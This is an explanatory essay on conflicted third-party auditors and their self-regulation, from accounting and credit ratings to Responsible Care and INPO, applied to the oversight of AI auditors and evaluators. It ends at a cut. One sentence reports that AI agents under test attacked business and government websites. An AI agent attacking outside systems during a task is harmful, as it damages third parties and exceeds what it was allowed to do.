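# Self-regulation by conflicted intermediaries and the oversight of third-party AI auditors

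## What is a conflicted intermediary, and who supervises it?

In third-party auditing, an outsider checks a firm and reports to people who cannot check it themselves. Accounting firms do this for company accounts, credit rating agencies for bonds, and certification bodies for products. More recently, a small industry of auditors and evaluators has begun to do it for AI systems. The firm being checked, the auditee, often chooses and pays the checker. Somebody therefore has to supervise the checkers, and quite often they have run the supervisory body themselves.

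In AI, a developer hires an auditor, the auditor examines the developer and issues a report, a supervisor checks the auditor, and customers and the public rely on the result. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, announced that Schellman Compliance had issued it a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Schellman was accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American body that judges whether certifiers are competent. Anthropic hoped the certificate would reassure its partners and the public.

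The public has to trust that Schellman examined Anthropic carefully and that ANAB examined Schellman carefully, and it can observe neither examination. The certificate covers a management system, meaning policies, roles and testing processes. It does not assess how dangerous any particular Claude model is, though a casual reader might assume it does.

### Who checks what

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules for shareholders and lenders. An AI auditor checks a developer's systems and practices against a law, a technical standard or the developer's own published safety policy, and writes for regulators, customers and the public. Certifiers also work against a published standard, but they sell the certificate itself, which a buyer can use without reading the file behind it. A rating agency gives an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, using its own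 scale and method, and investors use that opinion to price bonds. An evaluator tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, with or without a formal standard. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, and outsiders see only what is published.

Evaluation and auditing are easily confused. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the certification industry, defines an audit as an assessment against requirements that have already been set. If an evaluator finds that a model can help a novice write working malware, that result is a measurement, and it becomes an audit finding only once someone has decided how much help is too much.

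*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard for audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These audits must include both evaluation and verification. The paper defines evaluation as any measurement or analysis of AI systems and the organisations that run them, and verification as confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training. Auditors also need deep access to information that the developer does not publish. Most outside assessments at the time fell short because they relied on public information and public products.

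ISO/IEC also sorts checks by who performs them. A first-party check comes from the organisation that supplies the thing being checked, a second-party check from someone with a user's interest in it, and a third-party check from someone who is independent of the supplier and has no such interest. A consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control is doing a first-party check, even if the consultant works for a separate firm. Purchasers count as second parties, and so do regulators who enforce product law to protect consumers, since ISO/IEC takes them to represent users. On that reading, a government institute that tests a model before release is probably a second party as well.

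### Two conflicts

A conflicted intermediary is a third-party checker that has an interest in keeping the auditee satisfied, because the auditee pays it, chooses it, buys advice from it or controls its access. A checker can have this conflict and still be independent. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, which can mean freedom from conflicts of interest. An audit firm with its own owners and staff is free of the developer's control, but it may still badly want to keep the developer happy.

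An auditor who depends on the auditee for future work has a client conflict, even if nobody is corrupt. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company annual reports. It sorts auditors into public bodies, auditors appointed by a public body, auditors selected by the auditee, and internal auditors. Publicly appointed and auditee-selected auditors both want to be hired again. In the idealised version, the publicly appointed auditor earns the next job by good work, whereas the auditee-selected auditor earns it by leniency. Real cases are less clear-cut, and Stein and colleagues add that many publicly appointed auditors also have conflicts, for instance because they sell consulting on the side.

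An AI evaluator's need for access can create a conflict of interest just as a fee can, because the models sit on the developer's computers and even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's permission to test them. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." This is one politician's second-hand account, so it is weak evidence of how often evaluators hold back, but it does identify a pressure that a ban on fees would not remove. Brundage and colleagues report that developers grant access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

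The other conflict, the supervisory conflict, arises when the checkers or their clients govern or fund the supervisor. For example, a disciplinary board of audit partners may have to decide whether to expel a rival firm for inadequate audit records. Expulsion would set a rule that the partners' own firms must follow and publicize that audits in their trade can be bad, while a quiet reprimand would do neither.

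Money from the clients can have a similar effect. The usual model in the AI debate is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes it as an industry-funded body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Public governors must outnumber industry representatives on its board. Critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts and their majority no longer does much to keep the board independent.

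Removing one conflict leaves the other in place. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping a developer as a client is worth $2 million to an auditor, careful work costs $500,000 more than careless work, and expulsion from the trade would cost the auditor $20 million.

- **Only the supervisor is fixed.** A strict public body catches and expels one lenient auditor in twenty, but the developer still chooses its auditor. Leniency protects $2 million of business at an expected cost of $1 million, so leniency pays.
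- **Only the client relationship is fixed.** A government office assigns auditors, so nobody gains by pleasing the developer. But a board of audit partners does the supervising, and it expels one careless firm in a hundred. Skimping saves $500,000 at an expected cost of $200,000, so skimping pays.
- **Both are fixed.** Skimping saves $500,000 at an expected cost of $1 million, and careful work finally becomes the better bargain.

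Supervision alone could be enough in principle. A supervisor that expelled one lenient auditor in five would impose an expected cost of $4 million, enough to outweigh the auditor's incentive to please the client. This calculation does not show whether any real supervisor catches that many, which has to be judged from the record of accounting and the other trades.

### Four ways to supervise checkers

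Societies have tried four main arrangements, which differ in who writes the rules, who pays, who investigates and who can remove a bad checker.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who pays | Who investigates | Who can expel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body run by members | The members, or a board they elect | The members, through dues and fees | The body's staff or committees of members | The body, though only from membership unless a law ties membership to practice |
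| Peer review | Usually the profession's association | Usually the audit firm under review | Another audit firm | Not the reviewer, who reports to the association or a licensing board |
| Public oversight body | The body itself, often with government approval | A compulsory levy, or taxpayers | The body's own inspectors | The body, and expulsion ends the right to do the work |
| Government designation of private checkers | A government agency sets the criteria; the checkers often bring their own methods | Auditees usually pay the checkers; fees or taxes pay for the agency | The agency | The agency, by withdrawing the designation |

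The simplest form of self-regulation is a body run by its members, which creates a conflict of interest because the members supervise themselves. Its defenders argue that practitioners have the expertise to recognize bad work. FINRA is a mixed case, since the industry funds it but a government agency, the SEC, oversees it and outsiders hold most of its board seats. Anyone who proposes "a FINRA for AI" therefore has to specify which parts of FINRA they mean, because industry funding is much easier to copy than SEC oversight.

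Peer review brings in a competent outsider at low cost, but it also recreates the client conflict between two audit firms. In the American accountants' programme, the firm under review usually chooses and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer has an incentive to keep the firm as a client. ISO/IEC uses the related term "peer assessment" for certifiers and similar bodies that belong to a mutual recognition group and assess one another. This adds a further problem, because an assessor may later be assessed by the body it is reviewing.

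A public oversight body takes supervision out of the auditors' control. The standard example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The SEC appoints its members and approves its rules. Its funding comes from the auditees, since listed companies and brokers pay a levy, but no single company can withhold its share when it dislikes an inspection. This protects the board, and suggests that the payer's power to stop paying matters more than the payer's identity. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval.

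None of this touches the client conflict. Listed companies still hire and pay their auditors, and PCAOB inspectors arrive afterwards.

Under government designation, the state approves private bodies to carry out checks. California adopted this approach in 2026 with a law on independent verification organizations (IVOs), the American term for private bodies that government designates or licenses to assess AI systems or developers. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will set the criteria and can suspend or end a designation, while an IVO may still charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee, as long as payment does not depend on the result. That condition limits the most obvious conflict of interest, but the IVO still gets its income from the company it assesses.

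Stein and colleagues split an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and note that an audit of the auditor follows similar steps. A supervisor may control only one of these steps. For example, an agency that writes excellent criteria but never inspects the audit files leaves the collection of evidence to the firms it supervises.

### Registration, accreditation and licensing

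Expulsion penalises an auditor only if the auditor loses something by it, and what it loses depends on the kind of approval it held. Registration puts an auditor on a list, and if the list is voluntary, an auditor removed from it can keep working. Accreditation means that a recognised body has judged the auditor competent. Licensing gives permission to practise, which the licensing authority can withdraw. An accountant who signs an audit opinion without a licence, for example, is breaking the law.

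Accreditation falls between the two. ISO/IEC defines it as a third party's formal statement that a checker is competent, impartial and consistent in specific tasks. An accreditor's authority may come from government, contracts or market acceptance. In the last two cases, a checker that loses accreditation loses only customers. A checker can also be accredited by several bodies. BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced in March 2026 that it had become the first to hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from three national bodies, in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. This is a selling point for BSI, but in principle a choice of accreditors also lets a weaker certifier shop for the most favourable result, as auditees do.

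A law's label for a scheme is not a reliable guide to how the scheme works. California's second auditor law of 2026, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), uses the term registration and requires a public notice that listing is not an endorsement. Yet from 2029 nobody may sell or perform a covered AI audit in the state without registering, and the agency can remove violators. The agency can therefore exclude auditors as a licensing body would, but auditors do not have to show competence to register.

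When NTIA, the US Commerce Department's adviser on telecommunications and information policy, sought public comments on AI accountability, the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, recommended professional licensure, peer review and inspection for AI auditors. NTIA agreed that professional standards could strengthen audits, but warned that overly concentrated or stringent credentials could shrink an already small supply of evaluators. Other commenters doubted that formal independence rules would do much, because those who pay auditors can still capture them. Letting established auditors control entry to the profession also creates a conflict of interest, because strict requirements protect their fees as well as the public. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these purposes determines how strict the requirements are.

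These questions became practical for AI in 2026. Jefferson Public Radio reported that AI agents under test had attacked business and government websites, and that nearly 30 countries had backed a call for independent evaluations. In September, OpenAI said the largest AI companies were working on a standards body modeled on FINRA (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By 6 December, the labs had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

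## Why do checkers go easy on the clients who pay them?

The auditors that the AI labs agreed to hire in December 2026 will worry that a client who dislikes their report may not hire them again. Accountants and rating agencies have had the same worry for decades, and most of the research on how it affects a checker's judgement is about those two trades.

### Fear of dismissal

Companies hire their own auditors. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reviews studies showing that companies are more likely to switch auditors after a critical report. Auditors who know this have a reason to write fewer critical reports. According to the review, the evidence that fear of dismissal leads to worse audits is only indirect.

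Suppose an auditor has done the work properly, has found a serious fault, and now has to decide whether to report it. Reporting it honestly pays when

p × L ≥ d × R

Here p is the chance that a false pass is exposed, and L is what the auditor loses if it is. On the other side, d is the added chance of losing the client after honestly failing it, and R is the present value of the profits the client would have brought.

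Invented figures show how demanding this is. Let d be 0.4, R be $3 million and p be 0.05. Honesty then costs the auditor an expected $1.2 million. Because only one false pass in twenty is exposed, exposure must cost the auditor more than $24 million to outweigh that loss, or eight times what the client is worth. If one in five were exposed, the threshold would fall to $6 million. If the client could not dismiss the auditor, d would be zero and the auditor would gain nothing from a false pass.

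Auditors sometimes bid low for a new client and hope to earn the money back later through higher audit fees or by selling other services. A purely calculating auditor should ignore the early discount, since that money is already spent, and consider only future profits. Moore and colleagues cite some evidence that low bids still make auditors more willing to give way to clients, but they also cite work that finds the opposite.

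Even in a large firm that no single client can sink, the partner in charge of an account can have a personal reason to go easy on the client. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the firm has 100 equal partners and that exposure would cost it $24 million. Each partner's share is $240,000, or an expected $12,000 when p is 0.05. If losing the account would cost the partner in charge $500,000 in future pay, honestly failing the client costs that partner an expected $200,000, even though the firm as a whole breaks even.

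Audit firms can review their partners' work internally to correct for leniency toward paying clients. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, had a Professional Standards Group for this purpose, but the firm's most senior people overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. Research on whether bigger audit firms resist pressure better has been inconclusive.

### Shopping for a verdict

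A client can avoid a bad report by collecting provisional verdicts from several checkers and paying for the one it likes. This was normal practice in credit rating for a long time. A company that wanted to sell bonds could see an agency's proposed rating privately, and usually paid only if it chose to have the rating published.

Shopping for ratings inflates them even when every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, model a seller who can obtain two ratings, each right on average, and publish only the higher. The published rating is then too high on average. If the agencies' errors are independent and normally distributed, it overshoots the truth by about 0.56 standard deviations when the seller picks the best of two ratings, and by about 0.85 with the best of three. Adding competing agencies therefore makes the problem worse.

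Ratings shopping is limited in the model because investors pay more when they know more. If an asset is simple, the two ratings are nearly the same, and the seller gains almost nothing by hiding the lower one. As assets get harder to rate, the ratings differ more and hiding the lower one becomes profitable. When assets are extremely complex, the ratings are so noisy that investors largely ignore them, and the seller stops buying them.

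This depends on investors not realising that sellers choose which ratings to publish. If they did, they would treat a missing rating as a bad one, and sellers would have to publish everything. Skreta and Veldkamp defend their assumption by supposing that assets grow complex faster than investors can learn from defaults. That defence is stronger for a new market, such as AI evaluation, than for an old one. If two evaluators can reach different results on the same model, a developer that is free to choose which result to publish has the same opportunity as the bond seller.

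*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models agencies that can also be dishonest. The agency sets a fee, forms a private view of whether an investment is good or bad, and proposes a rating. The seller will never pay to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one. It inflates the rating whenever the fee exceeds what it expects to lose from damage to its reputation. This is the honesty condition with d equal to 1 and R equal to the fee, because an honest bad rating is certain to lose the sale.

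The fee in turn depends on which investors are buying. Some investors in the model see through the agency's incentives, while others take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their pay hardly depends on how the investments perform. The more trusting investors there are, the more a good rating is worth to the seller and the more the agency can charge for it. Booms bring in trusting investors, which raises the reward for inflating ratings. They also make defaults rarer, which lowers the risk of exposure. Mortgage ratings before 2008 fit that pattern.

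Bolton and colleagues find that, over a broad range of assumptions, a market with two rating agencies serves investors and sellers worse than a market with one. Each of two rival agencies does earn less by inflating ratings than a monopolist would, because a second good rating adds less than the first. But each also has less future business to protect, and the seller can shop between them for a better rating.

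Each proposed remedy addresses a different problem in the model. Charging for a rating before the result is known removes the agency's reason to inflate it. Sellers could still shop for the best rating, so every rating they request must be published. An agency that has already been paid may also get lazy, so someone has to check its methods. California's ban on result-dependent fees for independent verification organizations is close to the first remedy.

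### When is reputation enough?

Rating agencies usually reply that inflating ratings would be irrational because their reputation is all they have to sell. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested this argument in a formal model and found that it holds only if a large enough share of the agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products, since that other income is what the agency stands to lose. Once complex products become its main business, the agency is bound to be too lax some of the time, and when accurate ratings have earned it a good enough reputation, it inflates every time.

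Reputation is enough to keep a checker strict only in a fairly specific market. Bad passes have to come to light soon and be traceable to the checker, so that p is high. The checker also needs many other clients who would leave after an exposure, so that L is large, and it can't depend heavily on any one client. Audits of frontier developers seem unlikely to meet the last two conditions, because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor with three of them as clients has little other business of that kind to lose.

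L can also be smaller than it looks. In the opinion piece *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl accepts that Andersen's clients abandoned it after Enron, but says that governments have since chosen not to put large accounting firms out of business because so few remain. Scholl notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of $745,000. If that fine were the whole of L, with d still at 0.4, even certain exposure would keep an auditor honest only about clients worth less than roughly $1.9 million. Lawsuits and lost customers can add to a fine, and for a small firm they may be most of the loss.

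### The wish to sell advice

An auditor who also sells consulting to a client loses more if that client leaves. In the invented example, if advisory work raises R from $3 million to $9 million, the loss the auditor must face on exposure to stay honest rises from $24 million to $72 million. By 1999 the major accounting firms earned 66 per cent of their revenue and 70 per cent of their profits from services other than auditing, so R had grown a great deal in practice too.

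Audit firms defended selling advice to the clients they audited by arguing that an auditor who has worked on a client's systems understands them better and should find more problems. In 2000 the SEC proposed to ban several kinds of this advice. The firms lobbied hard, members of Congress pressured the SEC, and the compromise let the advice continue as long as companies disclosed what they paid for it.

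That compromise gave researchers the figures they needed, but they soon disagreed about what the figures showed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found that companies that bought relatively more advice from their auditors more often reported profits at or just above analysts' forecasts. These companies also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on accounting judgement and that a statistical model of the business cannot explain. Both patterns tend to appear when managers manipulate profits.

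DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, looked instead at companies in financial distress. An auditor who doubts that such a company will survive is supposed to say so in the audit report, and clients hate it. Auditors who earned more from advice were no less likely to issue the warning. Their explanation was that the threat of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the value of the client (p × L was still larger than d × R).

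Later work has mostly favoured the sceptics, who doubt that advisory fees lower audit quality. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, found that the result on accruals depended on how one measured them. By 2006 Moore and colleagues could list three studies that supported an effect and six that disputed it. DeFond and Zhang (2014), in *A Review of Archival Auditing Research*, concluded that most studies had not found that advisory fees lower audit quality.

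These null results count against the claim that advice spoils the average audit, but they are much weaker evidence about rare disasters. Accruals are a noisy measure, and companies that buy a lot of advice differ from the rest in ways that could hide an effect as easily as create one. Accounting firms told the SEC in 2000 that nobody had shown a single audit to be tainted by consulting. Moore and colleagues reply that tracing one bad audit to consulting is nearly as hard as tracing one smoker's lung cancer to cigarettes. That is a fair reason for uncertainty, but it does not make the null results evidence of harm. The case for banning advisory work rests more on the size of R and the damage to public trust than on these studies.

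### Bias without bad intent

The explanations so far assume that the auditor knows the right answer and decides whether to give it. Moore and colleagues think that most auditors under pressure never make that decision. They describe a process they call moral seduction, in which the pressures build up so gradually that the auditor does not notice them.

In the first year of their four-year illustration, an auditor accepts an accounting practice at the very edge of what the rules allow. The next year the client goes just past the edge, and objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are actively covering up what happened in earlier years.

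*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes a laboratory experiment with 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules left the right treatment unclear. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor.

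The difference is modest, and it was not statistically significant when the auditors put their own values on the disputed items. But nobody's job or fee was at stake, and these auditors had good reason to be on guard. They had recently come from Andersen after its collapse, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

A second experiment tested whether people can drop the bias when they are paid to be accurate. The researchers put 112 members of the public into groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents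 believed that their role had lowered their figure by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

The researchers also gave some agents a flat fee, some a share of the client's gain, and some the hope of future business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations, and agents on a flat fee were biased too. In a third experiment, the bias was still there when every agent had a flat fee and some never met their clients.

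The experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, so it could have missed a real effect of pay, and $3 is a small reward for objectivity. It does show that agents can be biased simply because they have taken a side, even without a financial incentive.

This matters for the honesty condition, which assumes that the auditor recognises a failure. Raising L deters an auditor who knows that a pass is false but has less effect on one who sincerely believes it is correct, although heavy penalties may make a firm double-check its judgement. It also matters for self-regulation. Carnegie Mellon University's *Conflicts of Interest* describes research which found that doctors and financial planners, who usually write the conflict-of-interest rules for their own professions, showed a self-serving bias when they judged such rules.

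### Does it help to disclose the conflict?

Disclosure is the cheapest and most popular remedy for conflicts of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on such conflicts includes it. The idea is that people who know about a conflict will discount the advice accordingly.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. They divided 147 students into advisors and estimators. Advisors could examine each jar closely. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value with the help of an advisor's written suggestion. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses, and one group of advisors earned more when their estimators were accurate. The other advisors earned more when their estimators guessed too high, and only some of those estimators knew this.

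Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results:

| | Shared interest | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisors' average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimators' average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimators' average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Disclosure led the conflicted advisors to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators marked the advice down by about $2.50 more, which was too little to offset the increase, and their errors grew.

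Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisors who expect estimators to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate, and they may also feel less guilty about doing so once the estimator has been warned.

The dissertation acknowledges a flaw in the coin-jar experiment. Nearly everyone underestimated the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident. A second experiment, with 261 people, therefore used real house prices, which participants could judge better. It also kept each pair together for four rounds so that advisors had a reputation to protect. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisors with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those who had to disclose their conflict suggested $255,394.

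Later experiments have not settled whether disclosure helps. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) again found that disclosure can lead advisors to give more biased advice, while other laboratories have found that it helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) objects that in many of those studies it was unrealistically obvious that the advisor was lying. Cain helped start this line of research and is hardly neutral, but the objection is reasonable for auditing, where biased auditors often believe their own judgments.

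An auditor who can only give a pass or a fail has less room than someone estimating the coins in a jar to exaggerate in order to offset readers' skepticism. But a reader who learns that the auditor earned $9 million from the client still doesn't know how much to discount a pass. Disclosed fees are more useful to a supervisor, who can use them to decide which audits to inspect.

Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisors had reputations to protect. They found that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisors compete for clients. But those clients rely on the advice themselves and can leave an advisor who misleads them. Auditors compete for the business of the firms they check, and those firms have no reason to leave an auditor just for being lenient.

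## When does a body run by its own members punish them?

Other auditors have more reason than auditees to punish a lenient auditor, because a scandal at one audit firm can make the public distrust all of them. American chemical companies once had this problem. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, a decade in which an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites industry polls in which people who lived far from any plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A careful company in that position has good reason to make the careless ones improve.

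The best argument for self-regulation is probably that members share a reputation. *Reputation on a credence good market* (Chaserant and Harnay, 2011) models a profession whose clients cannot judge the quality of its work, and finds that high quality is more likely if the profession regulates itself. Supporters add that practitioners' expertise lets them investigate more cheaply and update technical rules faster than a government could.

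Critics of self-regulation expect a body run by its members to enforce its rules leniently, conceal misconduct and restrict entry. Strict entry requirements protect members' fees, while punishing an established member costs that member money and embarrasses the rest. The members who run the body can therefore benefit from being strict with applicants and lenient with each other.

### Why members prefer weak enforcement

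*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a trade whose members, called agents, handle clients' investments. Clients cannot see how an investment turned out, so an agent whose investment did well can report that it did badly and keep the difference. The members' body chooses in advance what share of bad-result reports to investigate, and it can penalise agents who lied. It aims to make its members as well off as possible.

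Clients can also keep agents honest by paying a success fee for a good result. An agent tells the truth when

u(f) ≥ (1 − p) × u(g)

Here f is the fee, g is what the agent would gain by lying, p is the chance of an investigation, and u measures how much the agent values a sum of money. An agent caught lying is left with nothing. If the body lowers p, clients have to raise f.

In this model, weak enforcement leads to higher fees rather than fraud, because clients pay agents enough to keep them honest. Competition among agents would normally push fees down, but no client can safely pay less than the fee that keeps an agent honest. The body still conducts some investigations because clients with good alternatives would otherwise leave.

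In the main example in Van Koten and Ortmann's *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (2014), an investment returns 200 a quarter of the time and 20 otherwise, so a successful lie is worth 180. Agents dislike risk, and each investigation by the body costs 10. The fees and client shares below follow from these assumptions.

| Bad reports investigated | Fee needed for honesty | Clients who take part | Members' payoff | Clients' payoff |
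|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | 83 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

Left alone, the body picks 32 per cent, although clients would be much better off with 67.

*The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), an earlier version of the model, weakens the argument from low cost because in it the body may investigate less when investigating becomes cheaper. Its penalties are also lower than clients would choose. Enforcement becomes stricter as clients' alternatives improve, but that result does not carry over to auditing, where the client is the auditee and may leave because enforcement is strict.

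### The threat of government enforcement

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty then add a government that acts in the clients' interest. It sees how much the body investigates and decides whether to investigate more itself. Its investigations cost more than the body's, and clients bear the cost.

In the numerical example, a government investigation costs 40. If the body keeps investigating 32 per cent, the government adds another 32 per cent, and the members' payoff drops from 17 to 10. If the body investigates 67 per cent, the government adds nothing and the members get 11. The body therefore does just enough to keep the government out, and clients get strict enforcement at the lower price. However, the members gain only one point by investigating more, so the threat is barely strong enough.

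Van Koten and Ortmann tried this game, and variants of it, on 168 people in Prague. In each pair, one player acted for the body and the other for the government, and both could see the payoffs. Usually, fewer than half of the pairs made the predicted choices in the early rounds. By the last few rounds, 50 to 60 per cent did, compared with the 11 per cent expected from random choices. Players acting for the government nearly always responded sensibly, while those acting for the body found it harder to think one move ahead. The experiment supports the logic of the model, but it cannot show that real bodies face payoffs like these.

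The threat also depends on the government seeing what the body really does. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (Van Koten, 2018) changes the model so that the body can announce strict enforcement and then practise something weaker. The good outcome then disappears, and the body leaves all the investigating to the government. The paper's remedy is fairly light, since the government only has to check that the body carries out its announced policy and punish it if it does not.

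### Why a body may hide the fraud it finds

*A repeated game of self regulation* (Núñez Errázuriz, 2000) models a body whose customers leave for good if they learn of a fraud. In the model, a body that finds a fraud always hides it, because exposing it would lose those customers for certain, while hiding it loses them only if the news leaks.

Careful supervision can still pay, because it deters fraud and so leaves less to leak. It pays when

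c < D × δγ(p₁ − p₂) / (1 − δ(1 − γp₁))

Here c is the extra cost per period of careful supervision, D is the income lost per period once customers leave, δ is the weight the body gives to the next period, and γ is the chance that a discovered fraud leaks. The body discovers a fraud with probability p₁ under lax supervision and p₂ under careful supervision.

With invented values of 0.9 for δ, 0.5 for p₁ and 0.2 for p₂, the body will spend up to 19 per cent of D on careful supervision if one discovery in ten leaks, up to 42 per cent if half of them leak, and nothing if none ever leak. The condition also fails whenever careful supervision uncovers more fraud than lax supervision does. Each extra discovery could leak, so the body is better off not supervising carefully.

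The same economist, who usually publishes as Javier Núñez, also studied the case in which customers are unsure how vigilant the body is. Núñez (2001), in *A model of self-regulation*, again found that the body has little incentive to monitor quality or expose fraud, but that a public regulator working in parallel could strengthen that incentive. The difficulty is that customers cannot tell whether an exposed fraud means that the body is vigilant or that the trade is full of fraud. A vigilant body searches harder, but its members also cheat less, so it may find either more or less fraud than a lax body does.

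*Does self-regulation work* (Lima and Núñez, 2015) tested this with Chilean students. Some played an organisation that sometimes found poor service by its members and could disclose it or keep quiet. Others played the public and guessed whether the organisation was vigilant or lax. Organisations disclosed 88 per cent of the poor service they found when everyone knew that vigilant organisations found more of it, and 35 per cent when everyone knew that lax ones did. Real customers rarely know which type finds more. In the sessions where players were not told, no clear pattern emerged at first, and players learned slowly and only in part.

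Núñez (2007), in *Can self regulation work*, adds the possibility that a guilty member bribes the body to keep quiet, even when exposure would improve the body's reputation. In the model, a bribed body still produces more vigilance and less fraud than no self-regulation. This supports weak self-regulation, but only where the alternative is nothing. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, reach a less favourable result. In their model, the body's investigations can displace the penalties that customers would have imposed by leaving, and customers can end up worse off.

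### Responsible Care had no penalties

The American chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 in response to its bad reputation. Every member of its trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently fell short, but it had not expelled any for this reason when King and Lenox wrote.

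King and Lenox compared members with non-members using reports that factories must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. The 130 companies that took part in 1990 tended to be large and well known. They were also dirtier than their competitors to begin with.

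Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. In the main company-level estimate, the yearly rate of improvement after 1989 rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the study is better evidence that the programme did not help than that it did harm. The industry as a whole still cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

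Companies chose whether to join, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. If companies that found pollution hard to reduce were keener to join, the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, dealt with this by predicting membership partly from conditions at a company's other plants. Strict local rules in New Jersey, for example, might make a company more willing to join without directly changing what its Louisiana plant emits. They followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and again found no reduction in pollution. In some of their estimates, members' toxic air pollution was 7 to 9 per cent higher than it would have been without membership, a difference larger than a typical year's reduction.

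The programme may have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it cut them by more than two thirds. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and appears on the news, while gradually reducing emissions costs money and few people notice if a company doesn't do it. Shared reputation seems to work better on failures that the public can see.

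### The nuclear operators had more to lose

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit and grade members' plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account, Joseph Rees credits INPO with a large improvement in safety.

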